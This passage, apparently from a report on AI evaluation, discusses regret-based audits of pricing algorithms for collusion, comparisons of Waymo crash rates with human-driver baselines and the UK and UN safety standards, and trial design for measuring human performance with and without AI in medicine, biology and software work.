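The auditor usually doesn't know the seller's cost, so it uses whichever plausible cost gives the lowest regret. If the seller in the example had a cost of 7, it would earn 3 × 10 = 30 at a price of 10 and only 2 × 14 = 28 at a price of 9, so its regret would be zero. The same prices and sales can therefore lead to different verdicts, as the table shows for a regulator who accepts a regret of 2.

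| Costs the auditor considers plausible | Lowest regret in that range | Verdict with enough data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 only | 10 | Fail |
| 4 to 5 | 6 | Fail |
| 4 to 5.75 | 3 | Could be either |
| 4 to 7 | 0 | Pass |

Hartline and colleagues found the same weakness in a simulation with two Q-learning programs, the type that Calvano and colleagues studied. The sellers' costs were again 0.1 and 0.2, and neither program was given a false cost. After a million rounds, most runs had settled at prices of 0.60 and 0.65, compared with 0.50 and 0.55 in the most profitable equilibrium. At its true cost of 0.1, the first seller had an estimated regret of about 0.012, twice the example threshold of 0.006. At an assumed cost of 0.3, the estimate fell to about 0.003, so an auditor who considered that cost plausible would have passed the seller.

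The first seller's price was 20% above the equilibrium, yet its regret was only 0.012. A regulator needs a low threshold to detect regret that small, and by the formula above, halving the threshold quadruples the number of rounds needed.

The researchers suggest investigating what costs are reasonable in the market, and perhaps requiring pricing software to record the cost that each seller enters. That would help, although sellers would then have a reason to overstate their costs. The auditor would also still need outside evidence about the market, though a range of costs is usually easier to establish than a competitive price.

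### Is it collusion if only one firm misbehaves?

In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*, Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2024) study a market in which the first seller uses a learning algorithm with low regret. The second draws its prices at random from a fixed distribution and never reacts to the first, so it cannot threaten a price war. The researchers prove that both sellers can still earn a substantial share of the monopoly profit, and their numerical results suggest prices of at least 74% of the monopoly level. In some versions, neither seller could gain by switching algorithms. The researchers conclude that the definition of algorithmic collusion may need to include such cases.

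Jason Hartline, who co-wrote the audit papers, disagrees. In *Clarification of 'Algorithmic Collusion without Threats'* (2026), he argues that collusion requires at least two complicit parties. The first seller is only learning the best response to the prices it faces, as any good algorithm would. If that made it a colluder, it would have no reasonable way to avoid colluding. He calls the second seller's behaviour non-competitive, and he accepts that regulators would have to act against such sellers whether they are manipulating the market or pricing badly.

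Hartline's definition is better for assigning blame, and it fits a law that requires an agreement. But under that definition, the first seller has done nothing wrong even though its customers pay too much. The audit's results are the same whichever definition a regulator prefers, because the second seller has high regret and the first does not. A regulator can therefore treat the market's prices as competitive only if both sellers pass.

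The seller's motives also don't affect the audit's result. The 2025 paper describes a hypothetical seller who tosses a coin to choose between a collusive program and a competitive one. If the competitive program comes up, the seller passes, even if the auditor knows about the coin. The researchers call their definition consequentialist and prove that data on prices and sales could not support a test of what the algorithm might have done instead. This is a strict form of outcome-based accountability, so a regulator who wants to punish attempted collusion will need a separate rule about conduct.

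### Does the test forbid useful behaviour?

A seller can fail the audit by charging too little. Suppose a seller with a unit cost of 4 sells 14 units at a price of 9 and would have sold 13 at a price of 10. It makes a profit of 70 but could have made 78, so its regret is 8, even though its customers benefit from the lower price. Hartline and his co-authors reply that a profit-seeking company has little reason to use an algorithm that optimises badly when good ones are available.

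That reply is reasonable for a large online seller with stable costs. It is weaker for a shop that keeps prices low now to win loyal customers, because the audit counts each round's profit separately and misses the later gain. The audit also assumes a seller's cost stays fixed. A regulator could spare generous sellers by counting only replacements with lower prices, but passing the audit would then no longer show the market was near equilibrium.

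Sellers whose algorithms don't guarantee low swap regret can still pass the test, because the auditor examines the prices they charged, not what their algorithms guarantee. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that in a simple market where the cheapest seller wins every customer, many such algorithms still arrive at the competitive price when both sellers use them, so these sellers should pass. In more complicated markets, however, the 2025 audit paper shows that a rival can manipulate such algorithms into charging high prices.

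Rules about conduct can also forbid useful behaviour. In *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2026) prove that a broad class of learning algorithms cannot reach low swap regret in every market without generating valuable information through prices. A law against every implicit information exchange would therefore forbid some of the learning that leads to competitive prices. Hartline, Wang and Zhang prefer to test results statistically and give legal protection to algorithms that pass.

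Their proof is a good argument against a blanket ban, but it does not show that landlords need one another's confidential data, whose use the RealPage settlement restricts. The researchers also recommend closer scrutiny of software vendors that pool such data. They list AB 325 as a complete ban on pricing algorithms, but it applies only to conspiracy and coercion.

Schwartz instead proposes a duty of care that would require companies to ensure their pricing algorithms are not unreasonably easy to lead into high prices. This would suit a small shop with too few sales for a regret audit, but a court would then judge the shop's precautions rather than its results.

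Legally protecting every seller that passes the audit would go too far. Some coordination does harm even though each firm's own conduct looks competitive. *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows this for auctions in which the bidders coordinate and the seller loses money. A seller with uncertain costs can also pass while charging too much. A pass could reasonably protect a seller from a case based only on its high prices, but not one whose emails show that it agreed those prices with a rival.

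## Comparing self-driving cars with human drivers

Unlike a competitive price, which economists can only estimate, human driving can be observed, and the police record many crashes. In 2022, vehicles in the United States traveled about 3.2 trillion miles, and police reports covered 10.5 million crashed vehicles. These data make driving the most developed example of a human baseline, which is the measured performance of a defined group of people on the same task. Even so, published comparisons of one company's cars with human drivers range from 4% worse to 100% better, depending on the city and the kind of crash.

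Waymo carries passengers without a driver in several American cities. The company reports on its safety page that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a driver through June 2026, with 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance.

### Which drivers

Waymo compares its cars with everyone who drives in the same areas, including people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. It wants to know how its cars change the status quo, and the average driver is a sensible baseline for that. But the drivers whom robotaxis replace may crash more or less often than average. Many passengers would otherwise have taken a taxi, and Waymo says there are no public data on how often taxi and ride-hailing drivers crash per mile.

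A stricter baseline is a driver who is sober and paying attention. Waymo uses a model of such a driver to judge how well its cars avoid collisions in particular situations. But it can't turn the model into a rate of crashes per mile, because nobody records how many miles people drive while sober and attentive.

The strictest baseline is a driver who never causes a crash. Any crash that was the AI's fault would count against it, so someone would have to assign fault in every case. Waymo's figures include all crashes regardless of fault, and the company doesn't publish its own view of who was to blame. The omission matters because nearly half of its injury crashes, about 88 of 183, were front-to-rear collisions, in which one car may have been waiting at a red light.

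The age of the car could also matter, since Waymo's fleet is newer than most. Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re tested this with insurance claims over about 25 million miles. Waymo's cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven cars overall and 90% fewer than those from model years 2018 to 2021. The age of the car therefore explains little of the difference.

### Which roads and hours

The human crash rate varies much more between cities than Waymo's does. These are Waymo's figures for crashes with any reported injury, per million miles:

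| Area | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% lower |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% lower |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% lower |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% lower |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% lower |
| All areas | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |

Waymo's cars have more injury crashes per mile in Atlanta than in Phoenix, yet their percentage reduction relative to human drivers is larger in Atlanta because the human crash rate there is more than three times the rate in Phoenix. A company could improve its overall percentage by moving cars to places where people crash more often, without making the cars any safer.

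Crash rates also differ between neighbourhoods, so Waymo gives more weight to the human crash rate in the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It doesn't adjust for the time of day, because the public mileage data are annual averages. People crash more often per mile late at night, so if Waymo's cars do an unusually large share of their driving then, the baseline is too low and understates their advantage. An unusually small share has the opposite effect.

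The comparison covers only surface streets in cities with almost no snow, so it is weak evidence about driving on freeways or in snow. According to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026), Waymo recalled thousands of vehicles and suspended freeway service after its cars drove through construction zones at high speed.

### Which crashes

American regulators require self-driving companies to report far more of their crashes than human drivers have to. Until a rule change in 2025, companies even had to report a car scraping its underside while turning into a parking lot. In 41% of Waymo's reported collisions that didn't involve pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists, every vehicle's speed changed by less than 1 mph. Human drivers usually have to report a crash only if it injures someone or does more than about $1,000 of damage, and many don't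 report it even then.

A researcher can correct for this by removing minor crashes from the AI's record or by adding unreported crashes to the human one. Waymo does the second, dividing the police-reported rate by 0.68, based on a federal estimate that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without this correction, the human rate in the table would be about 2.56 instead of 3.77, and Waymo's advantage would be 74% instead of 82%. Waymo does not make this correction for serious injuries or airbag deployments.

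A comparison can also mislead if it counts crashed vehicles for one group and crashes for the other. If two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had a crash in 100 miles. Companies report every crash that involves one of their cars, so their figures should be compared with crashed vehicles per mile. Nationally, the police record about 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles but only 1.9 crashes. If a researcher compared an AI fleet's crashed vehicles with the number of human crashes, a fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would look nearly 80% more dangerous.

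### Per mile or per trip

Passengers care about the risk of a trip, and a per-trip comparison has to count the miles a robotaxi drives empty to reach its next passenger. Suppose a five-mile ride requires two extra miles of empty driving. At Waymo's average injury-crash rate, a million such rides would involve about 4.7 injury crashes, compared with 18.9 if people drove themselves the five miles. The reduction is 75% per trip and 82% per mile.

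The calculation assumes that the passenger would otherwise have gone by car. Waymo says its service could increase crashes overall only if it raised total driving by more than 80%, but the threshold depends on what the rides replace. If they replace car journeys, Waymo's cars could drive 5.6 miles for every human-driven mile replaced before injury crashes increased. If the passengers would have taken a train, every robotaxi mile adds some risk to the roads.

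### The independent study

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, made its own comparison using crashes from 2021 to 2024. According to its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the researchers first removed duplicate reports and incidents that weren't real crashes, happened off public roads or occurred while a person was driving. That left 736 crashes from all the companies. They then judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They counted crashes that set off an airbag and usually excluded those after which someone complained of pain but left the scene.

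Only 22% of the 736 passed this test. Of those, 89 involved Waymo's cars, 64 of them with no human supervising. Only Waymo had published its mileage, so the researchers could not calculate a crash rate for any other company.

Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's rate was 68% below that of human drivers in the same places. It was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, but Waymo had only begun limited service there in 2024 and the sample was small.

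The filter greatly affects the comparison. If it had removed the same share of Waymo's driverless crashes as of the whole set, the unfiltered count would have been about 290, or 5.8 per million miles, making Waymo look about 45% worse than human drivers. The filter is reasonable, but it depends on the researchers' judgement of which crashes people would report.

### Why the percentages differ

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) presents Waymo's peer-reviewed results over 56.7 million miles. It found significantly lower rates of injury crashes, airbag deployments and serious injuries than among human drivers. The British government reports the overall reduction in serious injuries as 85%. The largest reduction by crash type was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, where injury crashes were 96% lower.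 None of the 11 crash types was significantly more common than among human drivers.

| Source | Driverless miles | Crashes counted | Waymo's rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IIHS | About 50 million | Reportable to police | 68% lower |
| IIHS | About 50 million | Any injury | 81% lower |
| Waymo, peer-reviewed | 56.7 million | Serious injury or death | 85% lower |
| Waymo, latest | 271.3 million | Any injury | 82% lower |
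| Waymo, latest | 271.3 million | Serious injury or death | 95% lower |

Most of the gap between 68% and 82% comes from which crashes are counted. The 68% includes both injury crashes and crashes that only damaged property, and Waymo's advantage appears to be smaller in the latter. For injury crashes alone, IIHS and Waymo nearly agree, although one removed minor crashes from Waymo's record and the other added unreported crashes to the human record.

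The difference between the 85% and 95% reductions could be chance. At the human rate in Waymo's latest data, people would have had about 12 serious crashes in 56.7 million miles, so one crash more or fewer would change the 85% by about eight points. Even the 95% is based on about 3 crashes, compared with 58 expected for human drivers. Waymo doesn't yet report deaths separately because its cars haven't driven enough miles for a meaningful comparison.

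The results for San Francisco are harder to explain. IIHS found a crash rate 35% lower than that of human drivers there, while Waymo's latest figure for injury crashes is 90% lower. The two figures cover different years and different crashes, and Waymo's neighbourhood weighting may raise the human rate. Drivers in San Francisco may also report fewer minor crashes than drivers elsewhere, which would make the human baseline in the IIHS study too low. Waymo notes evidence that reporting varies by place, but we can't work out by how much from the national estimates.

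### How far the baseline can move the result

In the IIHS study, self-driving cars had 64 crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. If that is 68% below the human rate, the human rate is about 4 per million (1.28 ÷ 0.32). The two adjustments below are illustrations, not measurements.

| Human baseline | Crashes per million miles | Waymo's rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As IIHS measured it | 4.0 | 68% lower |
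| Doubled, for unreported crashes | 8.0 | 84% lower |
| With 40% removed, for impaired or distracted drivers | 2.4 | 47% lower |
| Both adjustments | 4.8 | 73% lower |

Doubling the human crash rate matches the estimate that about half of all crashes go unreported, but it probably overcorrects. IIHS had already removed the Waymo crashes that people wouldn't normally report, so adding all the unreported human crashes would partly correct for the same thing twice. Some correction is still fair, because people also fail to report crashes they should.

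Removing 40% of human crashes while keeping all the miles makes careful drivers look safer than they are. If impaired and distracted people drove 10% of the miles, the other drivers would have 2.4 crashes in every 0.9 million miles, or 2.67 per million. That would raise Waymo's advantage from 47% to 52%.

The choice of which drivers to compare Waymo with matters more here than chance. With only 64 crashes, Waymo's true advantage could be anywhere from about 59% to 75% because of random variation alone, and 47% is outside that range. In San Francisco, the same 40% adjustment would turn a crash rate 35% below the human average into one 8% above that of careful drivers. Showing that Waymo's cars are safer than careful drivers in every city will require better data.

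### Britain's two baselines

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses both the careful driver and the status quo as baselines. It requires the transport secretary to write a statement of safety principles that aims to ensure that self-driving vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and that road safety is better than it would be without them. The transport secretary must consider the statement when authorising a vehicle and assess the whole fleet against it every year.

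A vehicle can meet one aim without meeting the other. At the illustrative rates above, a system with 3 crashes per million miles would crash less often than the average driver (4) but more often than the careful driver (2.4). A system that matches careful drivers could still make the roads less safe if most of its passengers would otherwise have taken the train.

The wording came after a long disagreement. The Law Commissions, the bodies that advise on law reform in England and Wales and in Scotland, considered three standards:

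- as safe as a competent and careful human driver
- as safe as a human driver who does not cause an accident through their own fault
- safer overall than the average human driver

Everyone who answered the Commissions' consultation wanted self-driving vehicles to be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed about how much safer. In their 2022 report, the Commissions left the choice to ministers. The government then proposed the careful and competent standard, which 56% of respondents supported and 39% opposed.

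### Testing behaviour instead of outcomes

The government published its draft principles in June 2026. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) proposes to set the standard at the level of careful and competent drivers and no higher, although the Act would allow a higher one. The ten principles mostly describe behaviour, such as obeying traffic law, anticipating hazards and adapting to the weather. They include no numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers.

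The main reason is a lack of data. Britain has no large self-driving fleet, and crash figures for a vehicle are available only once it is on the road, too late to inform the decision to authorise it. A rough calculation supports the department. In the areas where Waymo operates, human drivers have about 0.21 serious crashes per million miles. Even a fleet with no serious crashes would have to drive about 14 million miles before its rate could be shown, with 95% confidence, to be lower than the human rate. A trial with 50 cars, each driving 40,000 miles a year, would take about seven years to cover that distance.

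The department also doubts that it could build a good benchmark. Collision rates differ between types of road, local data are sparse, and some police forces have had problems recording collisions.

It expects that if each vehicle behaves like a careful and competent driver, the fleet will be as safe as such drivers and the roads will become safer. This prediction needs checking, as Waymo's record shows. Claims Journal reports that Waymo's cars repeatedly failed to slow or stop for school buses. A behaviour test could catch that failure, while a low injury rate can hide it. But a vehicle could also pass every planned test and then crash in a situation nobody thought to test. The Department for Transport's summary of an earlier call for evidence records similar doubts about whether structured tests can reflect real roads, and complaints that the approach relies too heavily on manufacturers'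 evidence.

Driving behaviour is also easier to describe than to score. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering defining a careful and competent driver more concretely, as one skilled enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. The US road safety regulator also plans to define "behavioral competencies" for self-driving cars and tests to measure them.

The British draft still allows the use of human crash data, but under its tenth principle, any comparison with human drivers should use comparable places and British drivers who are sober, attentive and law-abiding. Waymo's published American figures don't qualify, because they come from other roads and include every kind of driver. A developer that wants to use crash rates will need to know how many miles careful drivers travel, and Waymo says nobody has that data.

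The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, according to CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. ITS UK, a transport technology industry group, supported the draft in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026) but asked for clear definitions and objective metrics. Lightwood (2026), the minister responsible, said in *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* that the final statement would go to Parliament in 2027.

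### The UN regulation

International rules now also use the careful driver as a baseline. On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum on vehicle rules adopted the first global regulations for fully automated driving, which require these systems to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self driving cars* quotes a UN official who expected the regulations to take effect in January 2027, and the British government also expected early 2027. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) instead gave a date about a month after the vote.

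The forum adopted the same rules under two treaties. Countries in the 1958 agreement will accept one another's approvals, so a car approved in one can be sold in the others without further checks. The United States, Canada and China belong only to the 1998 agreement, which has no such mutual recognition.

The regulation has few pass-or-fail tests. According to the meeting reports in UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), it relies more on the manufacturer's safety management, monitoring after release and a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough. It also does not set a single method for comparing a system with a careful driver. Draft guidance, summarised in UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, would let manufacturers use a model of a reference driver, a list of behaviours or a combination. No option is presumed better, but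 manufacturers would have to explain their choice. Two companies could therefore both meet the "competent and careful" standard after making different comparisons. The forum may adopt the guidance in March 2027, according to UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

### Is a careful human too low a standard?

The Royal Society for the Prevention of Accidents, a British safety charity, thinks self-driving cars should be held to a higher standard than careful and competent human drivers. Its reply to the earlier call for evidence, *Automated vehicles* (2025), describes the careful and competent driver as "a floor, not a ceiling". Even careful people have lapses of attention and misjudge what others will do, and society tolerates some of these mistakes because people can't avoid them. A machine that watches in every direction and never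 tires shouldn't get the same allowance.

Waymo's figures strengthen this argument. If the average human driver were the only standard, its cars could have 5.6 times as many injury crashes per mile as they do now and still meet it. If the standard were a careful driver with 40% fewer crashes than average, they could have 3.4 times as many. A human baseline does little to stop a good system from getting worse, or to push a company to match the best system on the market. Other critics point out that the public holds trains and aircraft to much stricter standards than human drivers.

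The usual reply is that more people die while we wait for a better system. Waymo cites a modelling study by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, which found that releasing cars only slightly safer than human drivers would prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. For example, suppose human drivers kill 1,000 people a year, a system available now would cut deaths by 20%, and one available in five years would cut them by 80%. If the first system could replace all drivers at once, waiting for the second would lead to 1,000 more deaths.

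But no fleet can do that. If the first system handled 1% of driving, waiting would lead to 10 more deaths over the five years, plus any caused by the delay to later growth. The argument is also weaker once a much safer system is already on the road, because a stricter standard might then keep out only less safe competitors, and passengers could use the safer cars in the meantime.

The Department for Transport's better argument against a higher standard is that nobody has defined one. When it asked what driving better than a careful and competent person would look like, many answers described ordinary careful driving. Developers would have to follow the international rules and also prove that they met a standard nobody can yet measure, which could delay even a very safe system.

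That is a good reason to start with the careful driver as the standard, but not to keep it permanently. Once a British fleet has driven tens of millions of miles, crash rates will be available for the annual assessment, and the Act already allows ministers to require better than human performance. They could then raise the standard towards what the safest fleet has achieved. Until they do, a company's cars could get worse and still meet the standard, as long as they drove no worse than a careful person.

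## Testing with and without AI

Police routinely record car crashes, so evaluators can compare a robotaxi's crashes with those of human drivers. Few other tasks have such records. To find out how well people diagnose illnesses or write software without AI, an evaluator usually has to pay some people to do the task and measure the results.

### Human alone, human with AI, AI alone

The evaluator first has to decide which groups to compare. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of medical AI, describes a trial in which Goh and colleagues gave six written cases to 50 physicians. All the physicians could use their usual reference sources, and a randomly assigned group could also use GPT-4. The researchers also gave the cases to GPT-4 alone.

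| Comparison | Median scores | Question it answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Physicians alone, physicians with GPT-4 | 74%, 76% | Does giving physicians the model help them? |
| Physicians alone, GPT-4 alone | 74%, 92% | Is the model better at this task than physicians? |
| GPT-4 alone, physicians with GPT-4 | 92%, 76% | Does a physician improve on the model's answers? |

GPT-4 is long out of date and the trial was small, with a 95% confidence interval of −4 to 8 points for the gain in the first row. But a rule that requires a doctor to approve every AI diagnosis assumes the answer to the third question is yes, and in this trial it seems to have been no. The 92% also does not show that the model could replace a doctor, because the written cases already contained findings a doctor would have had to gather.

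Averages can also hide what happens when the AI is wrong. Sánchez describes a small study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 mammograms with and without AI. For cancers the AI missed, their median detection rate was 71% without its help and 39% with it. An evaluator should therefore report results for such cases separately.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) gives the final results of a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two complete screening procedures. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, which is the standard practice. In the other group, an AI system assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists and marked suspicious areas. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, those that doctors diagnose between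 screening rounds after screening found nothing.

There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had set a margin of 20%, and AI-supported screening passed narrowly, since the interval's upper limit is just below 1.20. The interval is wide despite the trial's large size because only about 82 women screened with AI and 93 screened without it had an interval cancer. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without, with the same rate of false alarms, and Sánchez reports that the radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%.

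These results are good evidence that a screening programme can use this arrangement instead of double reading. They give no information about AI reading mammograms alone, or about adding AI while keeping two readers for every woman. The researchers also didn't measure deaths from breast cancer.

### Building the human baseline

Companies often leave out details that readers need to judge a human baseline. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Wei and colleagues (2025) on reports that claim a model scores "above human average" without defining how expert the humans were. Some reports give no human comparison, even where one would be highly relevant. McCaslin and colleagues propose that a company state who the people were, how it recruited them, what they scored, how their test differed from the AI's, and what it did to get their best work. They also propose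 that a company without a human baseline explain why and offer another comparison.

Study participants should resemble the people the decision is about. If the triage model from earlier sections would replace a nurse phone line, the baseline needs nurses who answer phones, not medical students or leading specialists. Researchers often choose participants for convenience instead. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) assumes that most laboratory studies of AI assistance will use college students, who are likely to be motivated and already familiar with AI systems. Results from these studies may not apply to people without that motivation or familiarity.

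Qualified people can still do poorly if they arrive unprepared. In *TasteVal* (2026), which tests how well AI systems plan and interpret experiments, researchers recruited 24 specialists and paid each to study the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours before starting. Pay for the task itself matters too. *Incentive-Tuning* (2026) reviews 97 papers on how people make decisions with AI. Of the 88 that described the parts of their payment scheme, 47 mentioned both base pay and a bonus. A bonus for accuracy gives people a reason to try hard, but it also gives those assigned to work without AI a reason to use it secretly. Flat hourly pay removes both reasons, so a bonus with monitoring seems better.

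Evaluators also need to choose the human baseline's time and tools carefully. The *TasteVal* specialists had the same computing budget, deadline and AI coding assistant as the AI systems, but they could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. "Human alone" therefore included AI help with coding, which is reasonable for a test of scientific judgement but would be misleading in a test of programming.

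At least two specialists attempted each task, and the researchers used the best attempt as the baseline. The better of two randomly chosen specialists ranks, on average, at the 67th percentile of all specialists, and the best of five at the 83rd. An AI system could score below this baseline and still beat a typical specialist, so a report should give the number of attempts by both the specialists and the AI system.

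An experiment that compares people with and without AI also needs to assign them at random, since people who choose to use AI may differ from those who don't. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), which contains 33 guidelines for such experiments, recommends measuring participants' knowledge of the subject and of AI beforehand, then randomising within groups of similar people. Both groups should use the same interface, apart from the AI. The main analysis should keep everyone in the group they were assigned to, even those who broke the rules, because dropping people who gave up, for example, could make the two groups less alike.

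Graders should not know which group produced the work, so researchers can remove names and shuffle the order. Hiding the group is harder with written answers, because a grader may recognise a chatbot's style. Researchers can also have several people grade the same work to check whether they agree.

The guidelines also recommend a significance level of 0.5% for new claims about the effects of AI, instead of the usual 5%, and suggest planning for an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations. By the usual formula, a study needs 167 to 296 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size, compared with 99 to 175 at the 5% level. Testing whether AI helps beginners more than experts takes roughly four times as many people. The stricter level is sensible for a claim that AI makes workers more productive. In a test for danger, though, missing a real effect may be worse than a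 false alarm, so a regulator should look at the top of the confidence interval even when the result isn't significant.

The guidelines end with a template for reporting results. Each report should state the people, task, kind of AI access, comparison and period, and give the effect with its confidence interval. It should also state where more evidence is needed before anyone applies the result more widely.

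### Uplift trials for dangerous tasks

Uplift is the difference in results between people who have an AI system and people who do not. In trials of dangerous tasks, the control group usually has the internet, because a real attacker would have it too. Without it, the AI would look responsible for help that a search engine already gives. According to the guidelines, OpenAI has also used the word for improvements between versions of a model, a comparison that need not involve any people.

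The two main trials of 2026 gave very different results:

| Trial | Participants | Outcome | Result with AI, relative to internet only | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Active Site | 153 novices | Completing a series of laboratory tasks | 0.79 times | 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Scale AI and SecureBio | 57 novices | Accuracy on computer-based biology tasks | 4.16 times | 2.63 to 6.87 |

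*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) compared novices working with and without AI. Participants worked for eight weeks and received hourly pay and a completion bonus. The researchers blocked AI tools on the control group's devices, and neither they nor the statistician knew who was in which group. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 completed the series of tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without.

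Those numbers are too small to support a firm conclusion. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% and 19%. With a control rate of 6.6%, a trial would need about 320 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling, by the usual formula. When the researchers later pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. A modest benefit is therefore plausible, though this analysis was not part of the original plan.

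In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) studied the trial participants' conversations with the AI and found that its bad advice may partly explain the result. Models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes. The trial is useful evidence about mid-2025 models, but it doesn't justify reassurance about current ones.

The second trial, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), tested what people could work out at a computer, not what they could do in a laboratory, so the two results are compatible. Novices with AI also beat experts without AI on three of the four tests with expert scores. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had ample time, which may explain part of the difference.

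The AI models alone often did better than the novices using them. A trial with today's novices can therefore underestimate what a more skilled user would get from the same model. It also gives little information about how much AI would help a trained scientist, who starts from a much higher baseline.

Earlier trials were mostly smaller or less rigorous. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, lists a 2024 exercise with 15 teams that found no significant uplift, and laboratory studies with 8 and 10 participants. It also lists Anthropic's 2025 uplift figures, 2.53 times for Opus 4 and 1.70 times for Sonnet 4, and classes them as descriptive. Without confidence intervals, readers can't tell whether the difference between the two models is more than chance.

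A badly run control group can distort the result in either direction. Suppose 30% of people with AI would complete a task, compared with 20% of people who worked hard with only the internet.

| What happens in the control group | Controls who succeed | Apparent uplift |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone works hard and follows the rules | 20% | 1.5 times |
| Half give up because they got the worse tools | 10% | 3 times |
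| One in five secretly uses AI | 22% | 1.4 times |

Control participants who work unusually hard to prove they don't need AI would also make the uplift look smaller. Hong and colleagues asked their control group at the end whether they had cheated by using AI. Four of the 76 admitted occasional use, and leaving them out changed none of the conclusions. Zhang and colleagues tracked AI use on their own platform but could not rule it out elsewhere. They relied partly on hourly pay without bonuses, which gave participants little reason to cheat but also little reason to persist with a hard question.

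### When nobody will work without AI

A control group requires people willing and able to work without AI, and they are becoming harder to find. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), researchers at METR, which evaluates AI models, studied 16 software developers working on 246 tasks. The developers described each task before it was randomly decided whether they could use AI for it. They took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39% longer).

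METR (2026) began a second study in August 2025 with 57 developers, including 10 from the first. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new ones took 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more). METR considers these estimates unreliable, mainly because more developers were refusing to take part because they would have to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made the problem worse.

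Between 30% and 50% of the developers who took part told METR that they had not submitted some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take 10 hours without AI, and AI halves the time for five of them. AI then saves 25 of 100 hours, or 25%. If the developer withholds four of those five tasks from the study, the remaining six take 60 hours without AI and 55 with it, so the measured saving is about 8%. For this reason, METR thinks its estimates probably understate the benefit, but it can't determine by how much.

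Doctors may be willing to work without AI but do it less well than they did before using AI. Sánchez describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy. In the three months before AI was introduced, the doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of their colonoscopies. In the three months after, they found adenomas in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they performed without AI. The confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

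If this was a real loss of skill, it lowered the baseline. Suppose the same doctors find adenomas in 30% of colonoscopies with AI. That is 7.6 percentage points more than they now find without it, but only 1.6 points more than they found before it was introduced. A hospital deciding whether introducing AI was worthwhile needs the smaller figure. The larger one is how far the detection rate would fall if the software failed tomorrow.

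The Polish study was not randomised, and the mix of patients whom doctors examined without AI may have changed. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that found no such loss. The trial followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after it was removed. The six experienced doctors found polyps of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of colonoscopies before AI and 27.2% after its removal. For the seven less experienced doctors, the rate went from 31.9% to 36.3%. Neither change was significant after adjustment for differences between patients.

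For the experienced doctors, the Norwegian interval still includes a fall of up to 24% in the odds of finding a polyp. The central Polish estimate was a 31% fall in the odds of finding an adenoma. Although the two studies measured different things, the Norwegian result makes a loss that large less likely. Loss of unaided skill is not yet established, but it is a risk that hospitals should measure.

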